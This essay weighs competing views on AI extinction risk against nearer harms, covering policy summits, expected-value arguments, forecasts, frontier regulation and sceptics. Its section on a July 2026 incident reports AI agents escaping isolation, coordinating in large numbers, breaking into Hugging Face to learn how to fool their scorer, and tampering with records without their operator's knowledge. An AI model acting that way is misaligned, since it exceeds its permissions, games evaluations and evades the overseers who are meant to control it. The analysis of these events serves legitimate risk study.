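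Economic growth mostly took extinction's place, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. According to EPC's *The Paris Summit*, the Americans had objected to references to existential risk, but also to those on the environment and a role for the UN. The Diplo essay treats a speech by Vice-President JD Vance as the best expression of the new mood. Vance warned that when big companies ask for safety regulation, they may be doing so for their own benefit. Anyone persuaded by that could use the same argument against rules on biased hiring software.

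In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from existential threats but called the summit a missed opportunity. A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a broader declaration on digital infrastructure and social inclusion. Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, describes the declaration as strictly voluntary.

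## Where does he differ from those who put extinction risk first?

Governments have to decide how much effort to put into preventing extinction, even if talking about it takes little away from other causes. Kurbalija wants them to keep the risk in mind but deal first with problems that are already happening. Geoffrey Hinton also takes both concerns seriously but ranks them the other way round. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes him calling the possibility of smarter machines replacing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", though he added that bias and discrimination also needed urgent attention.

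### Eight million lives in expectation

The usual case for putting extinction first multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gave a simple version in October 2026. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, had announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and was setting up an institute for mathematicians who wanted to help. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that if these mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure represents a one-in-1,000 chance of saving everyone alive, a little over eight billion people.

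Gowers counts only people alive now, while the longtermists whom AlgorithmWatch criticised also count everyone who might ever be born. The argument works without counting those future people.

It shows that the work is worth doing, but not that it should come first. By the same arithmetic, a vaccination campaign that was sure to save ten million lives would be better. The 0.1 points is also an assumption, since nobody can measure how much an institute has changed the odds of extinction. If the change were a ten-thousandth as large, the expected gain would be about 800 lives, and many ordinary health programmes would save more. Gowers says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, and until recently he worried more about climate change.

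Kurbalija does not discuss this arithmetic in his essay, but his phrase "unknown unknowns" suggests the objection that nobody can put a reliable probability on a danger they do not understand. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) similarly writes that numerical estimates need data, which can be scarce or unreliable for unprecedented events.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio agrees that people should take uncertainty into account when they weigh risks, but replies that they must also consider the size of the harm. He adds that "uncertain" does not mean "unlikely", and that if a scenario is broadly plausible but vague, people should work out the details before they dismiss it.

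He tries to do this by breaking the danger into four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

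The overall risk is then A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D), where the middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Someone who answered 50, 20, 20 and 90 percent would put the risk of catastrophe at 1.8 percent. If the same person had only 50 percent confidence in the defences, the risk would be 9 percent.

Splitting the danger into steps makes it easier to discuss, but changing one guess made the estimated risk five times larger. Bengio's reply is a good reason to study the danger and take precautions, but it does little to support any particular figure, including the 0.1 points. Some precautions don't need a figure. He points out that international controls on biological agents apply whatever the exact pathogen, and that governments could likewise require licences, audits and tests of dangerous abilities without knowing what form the most dangerous AI will take.

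Bengio's priorities are closer to Kurbalija's than the headlines of 2023 suggested. Bengio wants regulation to cover all AI harms, and asks whether people should ignore future sea level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. Kurbalija would presumably agree that they should not. The remaining difference is that Bengio explains why the size of a harm should count, while Kurbalija offers no way to weigh one kind of risk against another.

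### How distant is the danger?

Kurbalija's essay describes long-term risks as "distant but disquieting". Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, proposes dropping the common label "long-term" for these risks. He finds it confusing when many leading experts think they may materialize this decade. As late as 2021, he writes, researchers tended to think AI able to threaten human control was decades away. The most respected estimate, from 2020, had a median around the middle of the century. Since then, many forecasts have shrunk to less than ten years.

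Kurbalija expected AI monopolies, a "mid-term" risk, in 5 to 10 years. Bengio, one of the best-known people worried about the "long-term" risk of extinction, had expected superhuman AI in between 20 and 100 years, but shortened his forecast to between 5 and 20 years after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. He therefore thought the long-term risk could arrive as early as Kurbalija's mid-term one.

In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic put the risk to humanity at 50 percent by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). Gowers mentions that in some circles it is not extreme to believe there is a 30 percent chance of AI killing everyone within five years. These estimates are personal judgements and could be badly wrong.

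"Distant" is the wrong word even if the short forecasts turn out to be wrong. Governments can take years to pass a law and build an agency to enforce it, so they need to start now on a danger that might come in 5 years or in 20. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI models went in four years from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. A government that waits for a firm date will be too late if the short forecasts are right. But if they are wrong, starting now will have used money and officials' time too early, and Kurbalija wants that time spent on other problems.

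### What the July break-in showed

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. During a test of their hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

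Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical. They joined anyway because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help other agents.

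"Unknown unknown" was already a poor label for loss of control, and the break-in makes it even harder to defend. The investigators could identify the models, count the agents and read their reasoning, and Bengio had warned in 2023 about harm from an AI's intermediate goals. The break-in also falls into two of Kurbalija's categories, since it was both a cybersecurity threat, which he lists as short-term, and a loss of control, which he lists as long-term. He made his remarks about superintelligence in the webinar that Digital Watch transcribed six months before the break-in, so they are not a judgement on it.

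The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to get a passing score. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they tried to tamper with records to fool the scorer. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Activity against Hugging Face had dropped by 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, so we can't learn from the attack whether people could have stopped agents that were determined to keep running. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not catch it lying but warn that they might have missed lies.

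One of them, Cotra (2026), was more alarmed in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months before, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, and she was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late. Her percentage describes how serious the incident felt to someone who knew it well, not a probability. The remainder includes most of what an extinction would require, such as a goal that conflicts with human survival and the means to defeat everyone who resists. But the agents had already done two things that many people would have put near the end of that path. They had cooperated in large numbers without permission, and they had kept going for days without the knowledge of the company running them.

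### Rules for uses or rules for laboratories?

Kurbalija would rely mostly on existing law and apply it to the uses of AI. Amodei wants new law for the companies that build frontier models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation with five parts:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators embedded in the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement
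- control over the pace of frontier AI as a whole

One proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

The July break-in is a difficult case for Kurbalija's approach. It began in a company's internal test, and the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it had no customers whose use a regulator could have inspected. Existing law could still hold OpenAI responsible, as Kurbalija's principle about owners requires, but only after the agents had entered another company's servers. Embedded evaluators would at least have been present before the break-in, though it is unclear whether they would have noticed what OpenAI's own staff missed.

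Existing law has the advantage that authorities can use it today. Amodei's plan still needs Congress to act, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

Amodei's proposal also comes from an interested party. Karpf (2026) wrote *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, published in September. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is pushing companies towards recklessness, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei's November plan partly answers him by calling for legislation and outside testing. A law modelled on the leading company's practices could still be easier for that company to follow than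 for its smaller rivals, and Kurbalija's worry about monopolies would then apply.

Amodei is also concerned about more than extinction. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists loss of control alongside cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. Kurbalija's own list includes cybersecurity and job losses.

### Power in a few hands, and harms that add up

The two sides are closest on the danger of concentrated power. Kurbalija fears that a few companies will control AI knowledge. Bengio counts the concentration of expertise, power and capital among the harms AI is already doing, and warns that rules meant to prevent catastrophe must not increase that concentration. Ideally, he would put the most powerful systems in the hands of neutral international organisations and keep their code secret. He says the governing group should be broad and representative, but doesn't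 explain how to choose its members.

He also thinks that protecting democracy reduces existential risk, because authoritarian governments have fewer checks on bad decisions about dangerous technology. On this view, a government that broke up an AI monopoly or stopped a flood of fake political videos would address both kinds of danger.

Kasirzadeh goes further, arguing that present harms could themselves grow into an existential catastrophe. In the familiar scenario, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligent system escapes control and causes a sudden disaster. In her "accumulative" scenario, no single AI system threatens humanity, but many smaller harms worsen one another and weaken institutions over years. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society could have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

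She illustrates this with an imagined scenario set in 2035. Fake videos have become almost impossible to tell from real ones, and propagandists use them to sway elections. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves and stop trusting institutions. Automated trading makes markets less stable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.

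Her account is one explanation of how long-term risks interact with nearer ones, a question Kurbalija left open. It would give people who fear existential catastrophe their own reason to care about the short-term risks he lists. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the same distinction to argue that many people in AI safety debates have too narrow an idea of how an existential threat could arise. If small harms can add up to an irreversible one, the precautionary principle Kurbalija endorses applies to those small harms too.

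The last step in the accumulative scenario, from combined harms to collapse, is the hardest to support. Societies have recovered from blackouts, crashes and bad governments, and Kasirzadeh has to assume that this combination would be different. She accepts that researchers still need models of how the harms reinforce one another and ways to detect when a society is nearing the threshold. A collapse also need not kill everyone, so her scenario supports concern about existential risk more than concern about extinction. Her account supplements the decisive scenario but doesn't replace it, since better rules on fake videos would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face.

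### Sceptics who reject the premise

Kurbalija accepts that AI could endanger human survival, unlike some others in the debate. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry whom Häggström quotes, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, governments should spend nothing on it, and there is no need to discuss priorities. Häggström complains that people who dismiss the danger rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it.

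Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of his paper *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy. AGI usually means a machine about as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), an earlier version of the paper identified three errors behind the fear of AGI: supposing that a machine can have general intelligence like a human's, attributing human goals and a drive for self-preservation to machines, and overestimating how much power superior calculation would bring.

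Mueller and Kurbalija both think that fear of future AI distorts governance, but Mueller thinks the fear is mistaken, so his objection would hold even if talk of extinction took no attention from anything else. His objection is also easier to test against events than Kurbalija's. On the second error, Bengio answers that AI systems already have goals, because developers train many of them to maximise a reward, and a system can pursue a reward without any human-like desire. The July agents, for example, broke into another company because they were pursuing a passing score, which required no wish to survive or dominate.

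Mueller could fairly reply that people caused the incident by setting impossible tasks and failing to isolate the agents, and that better engineering would have prevented it. Loss of control would then be a serious but ordinary safety problem. Gowers used to make an argument much like Mueller's second point, that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks his old objections are among those that come to mind first and have well-known replies.
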